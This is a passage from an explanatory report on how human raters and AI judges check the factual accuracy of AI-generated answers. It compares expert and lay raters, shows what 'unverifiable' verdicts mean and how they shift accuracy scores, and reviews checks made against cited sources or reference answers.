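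Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if its wording was clear and complete and its answer was correct down to the units and format. Some of the questions they revised needed only a better rationale. Their figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions they did not accept unchanged, they judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid. For most answers in engineering and the humanities, they could not tell whether the answer was valid.

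After these repairs, AI models scored 7–10 points higher on the whole test, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. The higher scores are not independent evidence that the new answers are right, because Zhai and colleagues had used leading AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs.

### What careful checking costs

The five-minute limit looks especially short compared with the time doctors took in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). The study compared AI-written answers to medical questions with Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies. For each of 129 facts from the AI answers, two doctors decided whether the review supported it, contradicted it or did neither. They also decided whether the AI answers included each of 119 facts from the reviews. A third doctor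 settled disagreements.

The doctors each took about six minutes per fact, so checking 248 facts took the two of them nearly 50 hours. They disagreed on 31% of the facts from the AI answers and 17% of those from the reviews, which left the third doctor roughly 60 facts to settle. That might take another six hours. At the same rate, two doctors would need 48 minutes between them to check the four-sentence answer about simvastatin, though its opening sentence would probably go faster.

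Even this work only established whether one text supported another, and the doctors did not have to find the review. Checking claims against the wider literature takes longer. In the *DeepFact* project, experts and in-house raters spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. The unaided round took about two thirds of the experts' time on the main test set. Reviewing AI verdicts took less time because the experts had fewer claims to review each time and already knew the material.

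### When only one person is qualified

A second opinion is useful only if the second expert knows the specific topic. In the *DeepFact* pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more errors when checking a report on retrieval, a related topic in which models look up documents before answering. Second raters with slightly different specialties often deferred to the first rater or settled on the same superficial reading. This raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

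For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people in 32 fields, all with formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field, to write questions about it. The same people then judged AI answers to their own questions, sentence by sentence, on a scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". Each answer therefore had a judge who understood the question, but most of the 2,177 answers had only one judge.

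Malaviya and colleagues re-checked the answers to 60 questions in engineering and technology and 60 in medicine, the fields in which they had expertise. They agreed with more than 85% of the experts' verdicts on most measures. But they could see each verdict as they checked it, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch. They did not re-check answers in the other 30 fields. The experts called just over half of the sentences "definitely correct", and the researchers suggest that the experts may not have had enough time to be more certain.

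The *DeepFact* researchers later tested some of these labels. They ran their AI checker on 200 sentences from four areas, half labeled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect", and it disagreed with 90 of the labels. They set aside 14 of those 90 sentences because they made no checkable claim, and experts re-judged 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict. The experts agreed with the AI on 28 of the 30. One sentence that the original expert had called correct said that an in-memory database keeps nothing on disk, but many such databases can save data there.

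This result casts doubt on the original labels but does not give their overall error rate. The re-check covered only sentences where the AI disagreed with the original label, so it could not find errors the AI also made. It also covered far more "definitely incorrect" labels than a random sample would, and these may be less reliable than the rest. The new experts could use AI tools, which may have made them more likely to agree with the AI. They also worked in the closest available field, so they may have known less about a particular question than the person who wrote it.

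### Errors and legitimate disagreements

An expert who accepts the claim that clarithromycin inhibits CYP2D6 has made an error, and would presumably withdraw the verdict on seeing the evidence. Most of the misses in *DeepFact* seem to have been of this kind. When the researchers later showed the students the test items and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the official answers, so they must have given up almost all of their 56 wrong verdicts.

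Two experts can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. The two doctors in the health study had the same review but reached different verdicts on nearly a third of the facts from the AI answers. Jung and colleagues point out that such differences can reflect the doctors' backgrounds and expertise. A third doctor's vote gives researchers a label they can use, but it doesn't prove that the outvoted doctor was wrong.

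Sometimes experts disagree about what a question means. One question in *HLE-Verified* concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts a piece when the two models are identical. The original answer was that it sometimes rejects a piece, because of small numerical differences between calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to "always", which is correct for the algorithm in theory. An engineer who had measured a real system could reasonably defend the original answer.

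A verdict can also go out of date. One dataset examined in *DeepFact* labels as true a claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. An earlier study supported that label, so the original rater may have judged the evidence correctly at the time, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

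Whether such cases count as mistakes depends on what the labels are for. Humanity's Last Exam required each question to have one objectively correct answer, so a legitimate disagreement disqualifies a question even if its writer's answer is defensible. For medical advice, removing these cases would hide uncertainty a patient might need to know about. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 unresolved questions as a separate group and recorded the source of each doubt and the kind of specialist who might settle it.

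## What it means when a search finds nothing

When Zhai and colleagues could not settle a question, they recorded why. Many rating projects have only one label for such cases, "unverifiable", and nobody who uses the verdict later can tell what went wrong. There are four main possibilities:

- No evidence exists. Nobody has published the relevant measurement, which may well be true of the 3.7% in the drug answer.
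- Evidence exists, but the rater did not find it. Someone who searches for the brand name Tecentriq may miss papers that call the drug atezolizumab.
- The rater found the evidence but did not understand it. The right paper was open on the screen, and the rater could not tell that it settled the claim.
- The claim is too vague to test. "Inappropriate cleaning methods are the cause of outbreaks" does not specify the methods or the disease.

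A longer search can find missed papers, and a better-trained rater can interpret them. Neither will help when the claim is vague and needs rewriting, or when nobody has studied the question.

The verdict also depends on which documents the rater had. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) apply "not enough information" to a claim paired with a set of evidence, so the same claim can be unverifiable with one set of documents and refuted by another. They had two people check 250 scientific claims, each paired with a related passage that was labeled as not settling the claim. In 27 pairs (10.8%) the label was wrong or doubtful, because the passage did support or refute the claim, or because the pair was ambiguous or invalid.

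Noticing that there is no evidence is easier than noticing that relevant evidence is insufficient. Qiu and colleagues trained an AI checker on examples in which a placeholder stood in for missing evidence, and it learned to recognize the placeholder perfectly. However, it misjudged all 54 test cases in which the passage was on topic but incomplete, marking most of the claims as supported.

Researchers can find out whether a checker missed the evidence or misused it by controlling what it sees. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave an AI fact-checker 293 claims and small collections of passages chosen from the evidence that human annotators had used. With a single search per claim, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, even though it had retrieved all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The AI model declined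 to decide on 15 of those 33, and reached a verdict on the other 18 that an automatic consistency check overruled.

Such small collections make evidence almost impossible to miss, so they cannot show how often an ordinary search fails. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. The same method would work with people. If a lay rater still calls a clear claim unverifiable with the decisive page open, the rater is having trouble interpreting the evidence.

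### Medical claims from Twitter

*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) asked raters whether they thought the missing evidence existed, which most projects don't do. Its dataset, BEAR-FACT, contains 1,448 claims from 572 tweets. Each claim links two medical terms, as in "dantrolene treats malignant hyperthermia". The two raters had backgrounds in computational linguistics and experience labeling medical posts on social media, but no formal medical training.

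The raters searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. They started with a ready-made query that joined the claim's two terms with "AND", and read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If these did not settle the claim, they reworded the query. After three minutes of rewording without success, they marked the claim unverifiable. The time limit applied only to the rewording.

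| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 679 | 46.9% |
| Partially supported | 224 | 15.5% |
| Partially refuted | 38 | 2.6% |
| Refuted | 60 | 4.1% |
| Unverifiable | 447 | 30.9% |

The number of unverifiable claims depends heavily on how much raters search. The ready-made query turned up enough evidence for 757 claims, and rewording it led to evidence for another 244. Without the rewording, 48% of the claims would have been unverifiable instead of 31%. Much of the rewording took little medical knowledge. In a sample of 50 successful cases, raters most often replaced informal words, such as "Rona" for the coronavirus. In other cases they broadened a term or spelled out an abbreviation such as IBS.

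For each unverifiable claim, the raters also estimated whether a longer search could find evidence. They said they could not judge 54% of the claims. For about 21%, they were pretty or very confident that evidence existed, such as the claim that magnesium glycinate helps the immune system. For about 24%, they were pretty or very sure that none existed, such as the claim that strontium in "chem trails" causes cancer. Wührl and colleagues describe the claims in this last group as ambiguous or general, so the group seems to include both vague claims and questions that nobody has studied.

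If the raters were right whenever they were confident that evidence existed, a longer search could have settled about 92 more claims and cut the unverifiable share to about 25%. But the raters were guessing, and the study did not test their guesses with a longer search. The 54% may be more informative. Someone who works in a field has a sense of which questions researchers have studied, but these raters usually felt unable to say.

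The raters had particular trouble with negated claims. They most often found support for claims that one thing causes or treats another, but for claims that one thing does *not* cause or treat another, they mostly found a refutation or nothing. Wührl and colleagues suggest this is because researchers publish negative results less often. The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. A good study that finds an effect can refute "X does not cause Y", but supporting that claim takes studies large enough to have detected the effect if there were one. Many reassurances about drug safety are negated claims.

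Wührl and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from a claim's wording alone, whether raters had found evidence. It caught only 18% of the unverifiable claims, so a project that used it to allow more time for such claims would probably miss most of them. They call the model reliable for verifiable claims, where it reached an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the model's "verifiable" predictions that were right with the share of verifiable claims it found. A model that always answered "verifiable" would score about the same, because about 70% of the claims were verifiable.

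### Two crowds and ten claims

BEAR-FACT also includes a small comparison in which nine lay raters and ten experts each checked the same ten claims. The lay raters were master's students in computational linguistics who worked on site. The experts were workers from the online platform Prolific who had studied a subject such as medicine, nursing or biology. The average kappa between two raters in the same group was 0.24 for the lay raters and 0.22 for the experts. Wührl and colleagues conclude that expertise does not substantially affect how reliable the verdicts are.

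The kappa scores cannot show that expertise is irrelevant, because they measure how much raters agree, and nobody had established the correct verdicts. Lay raters who all give up searching after three minutes will agree perfectly, while experts may disagree because they found different papers, each of them reasonable evidence. The ten claims also show little about how well either crowd catches errors, since neither crowd's majority refuted any of them.

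The expert majority and the lay majority agreed on eight of the ten claims, but on five of those eight, both had found nothing. On the other two claims, the experts found support and the lay crowd did not. Wührl and colleagues presume that domain knowledge explains the difference.

Experts succeeded where lay raters failed on two of the ten claims, which is too small a sample to prove or rule out an expert advantage. The 95% confidence interval for how often this happens runs from about 3% to 56%. A rate of 3% would hardly matter to most projects, but 56% would make lay raters unsuitable for the work. Other differences between the crowds also make the comparison less clear. The students worked on site, the experts worked anonymously online, and the screening for experts accepted people who gave their subject simply as "science".

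Some lay raters may also have misunderstood what they found. In 27 pairs of lay verdicts, both raters cited the same article, but one marked the claim as at least partially supported and the other as at least partially refuted. This happened in only 17 pairs of expert verdicts, even though the larger expert crowd produced more pairs. At least one rater in each such pair probably misread the article or the claim. The in-house raters' verdicts also agreed slightly more with the expert majority (kappa 0.40) than with the lay majority (0.30), though with ten claims that difference means little.

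### How much an empty search changes the odds

Whether finding nothing should make anyone doubt a claim depends on how often the same search would find nothing if the claim were true. Write F for "the claim is false", T for "the claim is true" and N for "the search found nothing". Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claim is false after an empty search:

P(F | N) = P(N | F) × P(F) / [P(N | F) × P(F) + P(N | T) × P(T)]

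In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. Lay and expert searches each find nothing on 40% of the false claims. On the true claims, a lay search finds nothing 30% of the time and an expert search 5% of the time.

| | Lay search | Expert search |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with nothing found | 240 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| False claims with nothing found | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
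| Chance that a claim with nothing found is false | 80/320 = 25% | 80/120 = 67% |

Before any search, each claim had a 20% chance of being false. When a lay rater finds no support for a claim, that chance rises only to 25%, because lay raters often fail to find support for true claims. When an expert finds no support, the claim is more likely false than true. Storing both verdicts as "unverifiable" in a database loses this difference.

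An empty search can even be evidence that a claim is true. If lay raters found nothing on only 20% of false claims, perhaps because well-known myths are easy to refute, the chance that a claim is false after an empty search would be 40/280, or 14%. But searches are more likely to miss invented details, since probably nobody has published a refutation of a percentage that a chatbot just made up. If raters found nothing on 90% of false claims, the chance would rise to 43% after an empty lay search and 82% after an empty expert one.

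A project can estimate these rates by including hidden test items, both true and false, and counting how often raters find nothing. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough version of this calculation. Ten people familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors, judged 661 claims from ChatGPT's answers. An automatic search supplied five passages for each claim. When these didn't settle a claim, as happened with 222 of them, the raters searched by hand. They found that 125 of the 222 were true and 76 were false, and they could not settle the other 21.

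The dataset contained 159 false claims, 472 true ones and 30 that remained undetermined. The automatic search had failed on 48% of the false claims and 26% of the true ones. Among the claims where it failed, at least 34% were false, compared with 24% of all claims. That share would rise to 44% if all 21 undetermined claims in this group were false. These rates would not apply to ordinary answers, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose answers likely to contain errors.

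Extra searching settled nine tenths of those 222 claims. Many of those that stayed undetermined were about specialist subjects, such as genes and black holes, or private matters, such as a company's revenue. In an early trial, the raters had reported that they needed domain knowledge to find and interpret valid evidence in fields such as genetics and astronomy.

### Scoring the claims nobody could settle

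A researcher who turns verdicts into an accuracy score has to decide how to count the unverifiable claims. Suppose raters check 100 claims from each of two systems. System A has 70 supported, 20 refuted and 10 unverifiable claims, while system B has 60, 5 and 35.

| Treatment of unverifiable claims | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false (lower bound) | 70% | 60% |
| Drop them | 70/90 = 78% | 60/65 = 92% |
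| Count them as true (upper bound) | 80% | 95% |

System A wins by ten points if unverifiable claims count as false and loses by fourteen if the researcher drops them. Counting them as false penalizes a system for true statements about obscure subjects. A Google DeepMind study took a similar approach, counting "can't confidently assess" as an error. Dropping unverifiable claims means assuming they are true as often as the claims raters could settle. It also rewards a system for saying things nobody can check.

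If S of n claims are supported and U are unverifiable, accuracy should be reported as a range from S/n to (S + U)/n. The range is 70–80% for system A and 60–95% for system B. Because these ranges overlap, a rater cannot rank the systems from the verdicts alone. The bounds hold only if the supported and refuted verdicts are correct. For example, a lay rater who marks the false warning about macrolides as supported raises both ends of the range.

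To choose between the systems, a rater has to estimate what share of the unverifiable claims are true. If the share is the same for both systems, they are equally accurate when the share is 40%, and B is more accurate when it is higher. The Bayes calculation gives a share of 75% after a lay search, which makes A 77.5% accurate and B about 86%. After an expert search the share is 33%, and A is slightly more accurate, at 73.3% to B's 71.7%. But the share may differ between the systems, because B's 35 unverifiable claims could be accurate but obscure, or mostly invented.

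### Two sets of label rules

Published tests differ in what they call unverifiable and how they score it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes an automatic score for long AI answers. The method first leaves out opinions, advice and fiction, then uses each remaining claim as a Google query. The checker sees the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results. A claim is "inconclusive" if those results neither support nor contradict some part of it, or both support and contradict that part.

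When three people applied these rules to 320 claims, they labeled 176 as supported (55%), nine as contradicted (2.8%) and 135 as inconclusive (42%). For 128 of the inconclusive claims, the results did not settle some part of the claim, and for the other seven, the results conflicted. Some claims were still too vague to check, such as one that mentioned "a systematic review" published in a certain journal in 2019 but did not identify the review.

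Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single category, "unsupported". That simplifies scoring, but 89% of the claims in the merged category were there only because ten search extracts had not settled them. On the human labels, 55% of claims pass under this rule, and excluding the inconclusive claims raises that to 95%.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separate the categories in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Their test, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages from approved sites.

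| Situation | VeriScore | JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or other untestable statement | Left out before checking | "Unevaluable" (9.1% of claims) |
| Evidence does not settle the claim | "Inconclusive", then merged into "unsupported" | "Not enough info" (29.2%) |
| One human rater finds evidence and two do not | "Inconclusive", by majority vote | The verdict with evidence wins |

Only two claims in JSFactCheckBench had no pages to check. In nearly every other "not enough info" case, the annotators had pages but could not settle the claim from them. Accuracy on the 1,738 testable claims is 53% if "not enough info" claims count as false, 79% if they are dropped and 86% if they count as true.

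When raters disagree, accepting the verdict that has evidence makes sense if the main danger is that raters miss things, because one successful search outweighs two failed ones. This rule is riskier if raters misread what they find. If each of three raters has a 10% chance of seeing support in a page that gives none, at least one will make that mistake on 27% of claims with such a page. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all the labels agreed on 94% of them. But these people were given the passage behind the original verdict, so the check tested how they read the evidence, not whether they could find it.

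JSFactCheckBench has a special rule for claims that something has not happened, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions an announcement, annotators mark the claim as supported. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by an AI model, instead requires the label "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not address the claim, so that missing information does not inflate the count of false claims.

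How strongly an empty search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. A weather agency publicizes its announcements, so finding none is good evidence that it made none. Finding no paper on whether a supplement causes headaches is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody may have studied the question.

Even with all the evidence in front of them, raters can disagree about whether a statement is checkable. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three researchers marked errors in 240 texts that AI models had written from data such as weather readings and phone specifications. They used "Incorrect Fact" for statements the data contradicted and "Not Checkable" for statements the data neither confirmed nor contradicted. When the researchers'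 error counts were averaged for each AI system, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.810 for incorrect facts but only 0.498 for uncheckable statements. On individual texts, agreement was almost equal, at 0.549 and 0.530, so the evidence is mixed on whether people find "Not Checkable" harder to apply.

Two AI judges differed more clearly. Their error counts for individual texts had a correlation of 0.680 for incorrect facts and 0.256 for uncheckable statements. In the 240 texts that people also marked, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged 80 uncheckable statements, about three times as many as the 25 flagged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

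### When a search finds false support

A search for a false claim may still return results, because other pages may repeat the claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people in the United States judged recent news articles, with or without a prompt to search online. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

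In the second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. The effect was about as large when new participants searched three to six months after publication, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

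In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results people saw. Searches about false articles were more likely to return at least one unreliable news site than searches about true ones (38% against 15%). Belief in false articles rose among people when at least a tenth of the links they saw were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sources. This fits the idea of a "data void", a topic with few reliable pages, where unreliable ones fill the search results. These findings do not prove that the unreliable results caused the false beliefs, since people chose their own search terms and may have differed in other ways.

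When people pasted a false article's headline or web address into a search engine, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". A lay rater who searches for a chatbot's exact sentence takes a similar risk if the sentence repeats a phrase from unreliable sites.

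People's existing beliefs can also narrow a search. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found across 21 studies on Google, ChatGPT and other platforms that people's beliefs influenced the search terms they chose, and that narrow results limited how far they changed their minds. A rater who already finds a claim plausible may therefore search in a way that confirms it.

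In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching also raised belief in true articles, so it was not harmful overall. The increase was 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, but it was small or absent in some of the others. In a set of mostly true claims, searching could improve overall accuracy even while leading people to accept more false claims. The experiments covered news, and the size of the effect could be quite different for questions about enzymes or tax rules.

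BEAR-FACT and JSFactCheckBench reduce the danger by limiting where raters can look, BEAR-FACT to PubMed and JSFactCheckBench to approved sites. This keeps out many unreliable pages, but it also excludes some good evidence. PubMed does not index everything, and JSFactCheckBench leaves out PDF files because long ones take too much time to read. With tighter limits, raters will more often find nothing on true claims, so an empty search is weaker evidence that a claim is false.

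## Checking against a cited source or a reference answer

A rater whose search is limited to PubMed or approved sites must still find the evidence and decide whether the claim is true. Many projects instead give the rater a second text and ask only whether the AI output matches it. This is a proxy check, a test the rater can do in place of checking whether the claim is true. Each of the three main versions depends on an assumption that a lay rater usually cannot test.

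| What the rater checks | What has to hold for a pass to mean "true" |
|---|---|
| The cited source supports the claim | The source is correct, current and fair to the rest of the evidence |
| The quotation appears in the source | The source is correct, and the words mean the same thing in their original context |
| The output matches an expert's reference answer | The reference is correct and covers everything the output asserts |

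Suppose the chatbot had cited the FDA label for all four sentences about simvastatin. A lay rater would probably pass the opening sentence and catch the wrong enzyme. The 3.7% would also fail, since the label gives no such figure for the two drugs together. The rater still wouldn't know whether the figure was false, but wouldn't need to know that for this check. The rater might still pass the warning about macrolides if they misread the list of contraindications.

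Checking the quotation would not show whether the chatbot's warning about macrolides is accurate. The words "macrolide antibiotics" appear in the label's list, so the chatbot could quote them to support its warning, and anyone who searched the label would find them. Almost anyone can do this check reliably, and it catches invented quotations, but it shows very little about whether the claim is true.

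Checking that a cited publication exists has the same weakness. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, automated this check by looking up AI-written citations in Crossref, a registry of publications. One person checked 115 of the citations by hand and found that the automatic verdict was right about 90% of the time. Of the 115 cited publications, 35 existed, and 25 of those were relevant to the topic. The citations came from two models' best and worst topics, so these are not typical rates. Even the 25 relevant publications may not support the text that cited them.

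A reference answer can help more, depending on how much the expert wrote. Suppose it reads, "No. Clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels and can cause muscle damage." This doesn't address the chatbot's errors about the enzyme, the macrolides and the percentage, so a rater who fails only what the reference contradicts will miss all three. Failing everything the reference leaves out would catch them, but would also fail a correct sentence about CYP3A4. If the expert had named the enzyme and mentioned azithromycin as an exception, a lay rater could catch two of the errors for the right reasons.

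### From truth to support

OpenAI used this approach for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected passages to support its answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare pairs of answers so that they could train the system on the preferred ones. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts independently, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective.

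Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for asking raters whether the cited sources support a claim rather than whether it is true. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, so people judge support more accurately than truth. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which makes raters more consistent. And users can follow the references to check an answer themselves. The researchers report that they did not directly test whether WebGPT fabricated less than GPT-3, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

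The procedure was still demanding. Raters read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy each reference was, and marked how well the references supported each claim. They repeated this for a second answer, then chose between the two. A comparison took about ten minutes, and most raters had at least an undergraduate degree. Two raters agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Because the choice also depended on usefulness and coherence, this figure does not measure how reliably raters judged support.

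Rashkin and colleagues published their "According to P, s" test in the same year. Raters using it judge only whether the source supports the output, not whether the output is true or the source is good. Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, with no background in linguistics, learned to apply the test to chatbot answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Five of them judged each example. An output failed if any part lacked support, if its wording was misleading, or if it left out important context.

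The raters could clearly tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones. In one set of chatbot responses, they passed 87–88% of the understandable answers when the AI model had seen the source document, compared with 22–25% when it had not. Agreement between raters on attribution (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across the four datasets. Their agreement with two of the researchers, who discussed 50 examples from each of two datasets, was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The researchers tended to be stricter, for example failing an answer about "John Mayer" because the source passage called him only "Mayer".

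These results provide little evidence about technical material. The researchers count as experts here because they read closely and knew the test well, and the subjects were mostly things like musicians and football clubs. Raters could also flag sources that required expert knowledge to understand. Flagging removed the example from their queue, and the agreement figures exclude flagged ratings. This rule is sensible when only a few sources are difficult, but a project on drug interactions that followed it might discard the examples it most needed to check.

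### Quotations that persuade

DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite narrowed the rater's job further by supporting its answers with quotations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) argued in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that a short quotation is quicker to check than a link to a whole web page. The system could not invent quotations, because once it started one, the software allowed only text that matched the retrieved document exactly. Without that constraint, the largest model quoted its source exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

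Raters then judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. The instructions added that an answer was not supported "if you happen to know the answer is false", so the verdict depends on the rater's knowledge. If a leaflet wrongly states that clarithromycin inhibits CYP2D6, a lay rater who follows the instructions will mark the claim as supported and a pharmacist will not. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, both raters should pass the claim, because it is true according to the leaflet.

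One comparison in the GopherCite paper shows how much a judgment about whether an answer is supported can depend on the evidence alone. Menick and colleagues paired the same reference answers to 115 factual questions with different passages from Wikipedia.

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
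| The sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |

GopherCite's own answers scored 80% on these questions and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. But it was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues conclude that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", because "supported" does not distinguish well between what is true and what a document states, and the document may even be about a fictional world.

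WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and every version of it beat every version of GPT-3 tested. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their instructions to people to favor reliable sources. GopherCite accepted whatever documents the search returned. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that judging whether a source supports an answer works better when somebody also judges the source. WebGPT still sometimes used poor sources. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

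Support is still a common standard, and some projects use it without claiming anything further about truth. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks summaries and answers that AI systems wrote from large collections of documents, and it treats those documents as the ground truth by definition. A claim is "fully supported" if a careful reader would naturally infer all of it from the documents, without assumptions or outside knowledge. Four freelancers judged claims about news stories, with nine or ten articles supplied for each, while one of the researchers had access to all 1,479 articles. For 13% of the 560 claims, the supplied articles were not enough and someone had to consult other articles. A rater who had only the supplied articles could have failed some of those claims even though the full collection supported them.

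### Comparing with a human-written text

Sometimes raters cannot read the source. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) tested DataTuner, an Amazon system that turns structured data into sentences. The data included restaurant attributes, facts from an encyclopedia database, and graphs that encode who did what to whom. Because interpreting the graphs takes training, the researchers showed crowdworkers a human-written text for the same data and asked whether the system's text conveyed all the factual information in the human-written one, with nothing "missing, added or repeated". Three workers judged each text, and the majority verdict counted.

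This assumes that the human text conveys the data exactly. Harkous and colleagues also trained a classifier to compare a text directly with the data, which gives a rough check on that assumption.

| Data | DataTuner, crowd's verdict | DataTuner, classifier's verdict | Human text, classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence graphs | 78.0% accurate | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Encyclopedia facts | 84.0% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
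| Restaurants | 92.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Video games | 86.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

The classifier flagged errors in up to 7% of the human texts. Some of those flags may be wrong, since the classifier matched the researchers' manual labels only 87.5–92.5% of the time on samples that included many difficult cases. Errors in the human texts probably don't explain the whole gap between the crowd and the classifier, because the gap on video games is 11 points and the classifier flagged only 3% of the human texts there. The crowd may have been stricter, and DataTuner had an advantage because it used the same classifier to choose its output.

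Errors in the reference lower the scores of correct outputs and raise the scores of outputs that repeat the errors. If 70 of a project's 1,000 references contain a mistake, a flawless system scores 93%, while a system that reproduces all 70 mistakes and is otherwise perfect scores 100%. Such an inflated score is a real risk when a system has learned from texts by the same writers, as DataTuner did. In the drug example, if an expert mistakenly named CYP2D6 in the reference, every careful lay rater would pass the wrong enzyme and fail the right one.

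References can also contain true statements that the source does not support. When Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters the human-written references from existing datasets, only 54% of the understandable news summaries passed. One summary said that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article did not mention. The journalist may have assumed that readers knew. If raters compare an AI summary with this reference and count missing information as an error, they will penalize the AI for keeping to the article. In a set of chats about Wikipedia topics, only 16% of the human replies passed, but their writers were free to add opinions and personal stories.

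### True details that the reference leaves out

Even a perfect reference cannot include every true statement a good answer might contain. The GPT-5.4 comparison described earlier was part of a larger test, in which Valjakka and colleagues had seven AI judges rate all 900 answers both on whether they matched the reference and on whether they were factually accurate. The table adds up the published results for three of the judges. The human rater had passed 499 answers and failed 401.

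| AI judge | Good answers flagged, matching the reference | Bad answers missed, matching the reference | Good answers flagged, factual accuracy | Bad answers missed, factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |

When GPT-5.4 had to match the reference, it flagged 76% of the answers that the human had passed. An older kind of automatic checker, which tests only whether one text follows from another, flagged 94% of them. To confirm that extra material in the answers was the cause, Valjakka and colleagues removed it from a set of answers. The share of good answers wrongly flagged under the matching rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, rewriting the instructions in more or less detail made no detectable difference as long as the standard stayed the same.

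Matching answers against the reference let fewer bad ones through, but GPT-5.4 missed only four because it flagged 778 of the 900 answers. Even in drug safety, where catching more bad answers might justify more false alarms, those verdicts would mainly show a developer that AI answers tend to be longer than reference answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instruction to use only the reference but flagged far fewer good answers. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the reason, but suggest that judges interpret an ambiguous standard differently. Human raters may do the same, so two of them could apply different standards while both believe they are following the guidelines.

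The more lenient rule creates a difficulty for lay raters that these results do not show. Raters must fail an added detail only if it is false, so they have to find out whether it is false, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. The human raters in this study could search the web, which works fairly well for trivia questions. But a lay rater who reads that clarithromycin inhibits CYP2D6, and has a reference that does not name the enzyme, has to judge the claim without help. Such a rater can apply only the strict rule by reading alone, and that rule penalizes true additions.

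### Qualified raters with a supplied document

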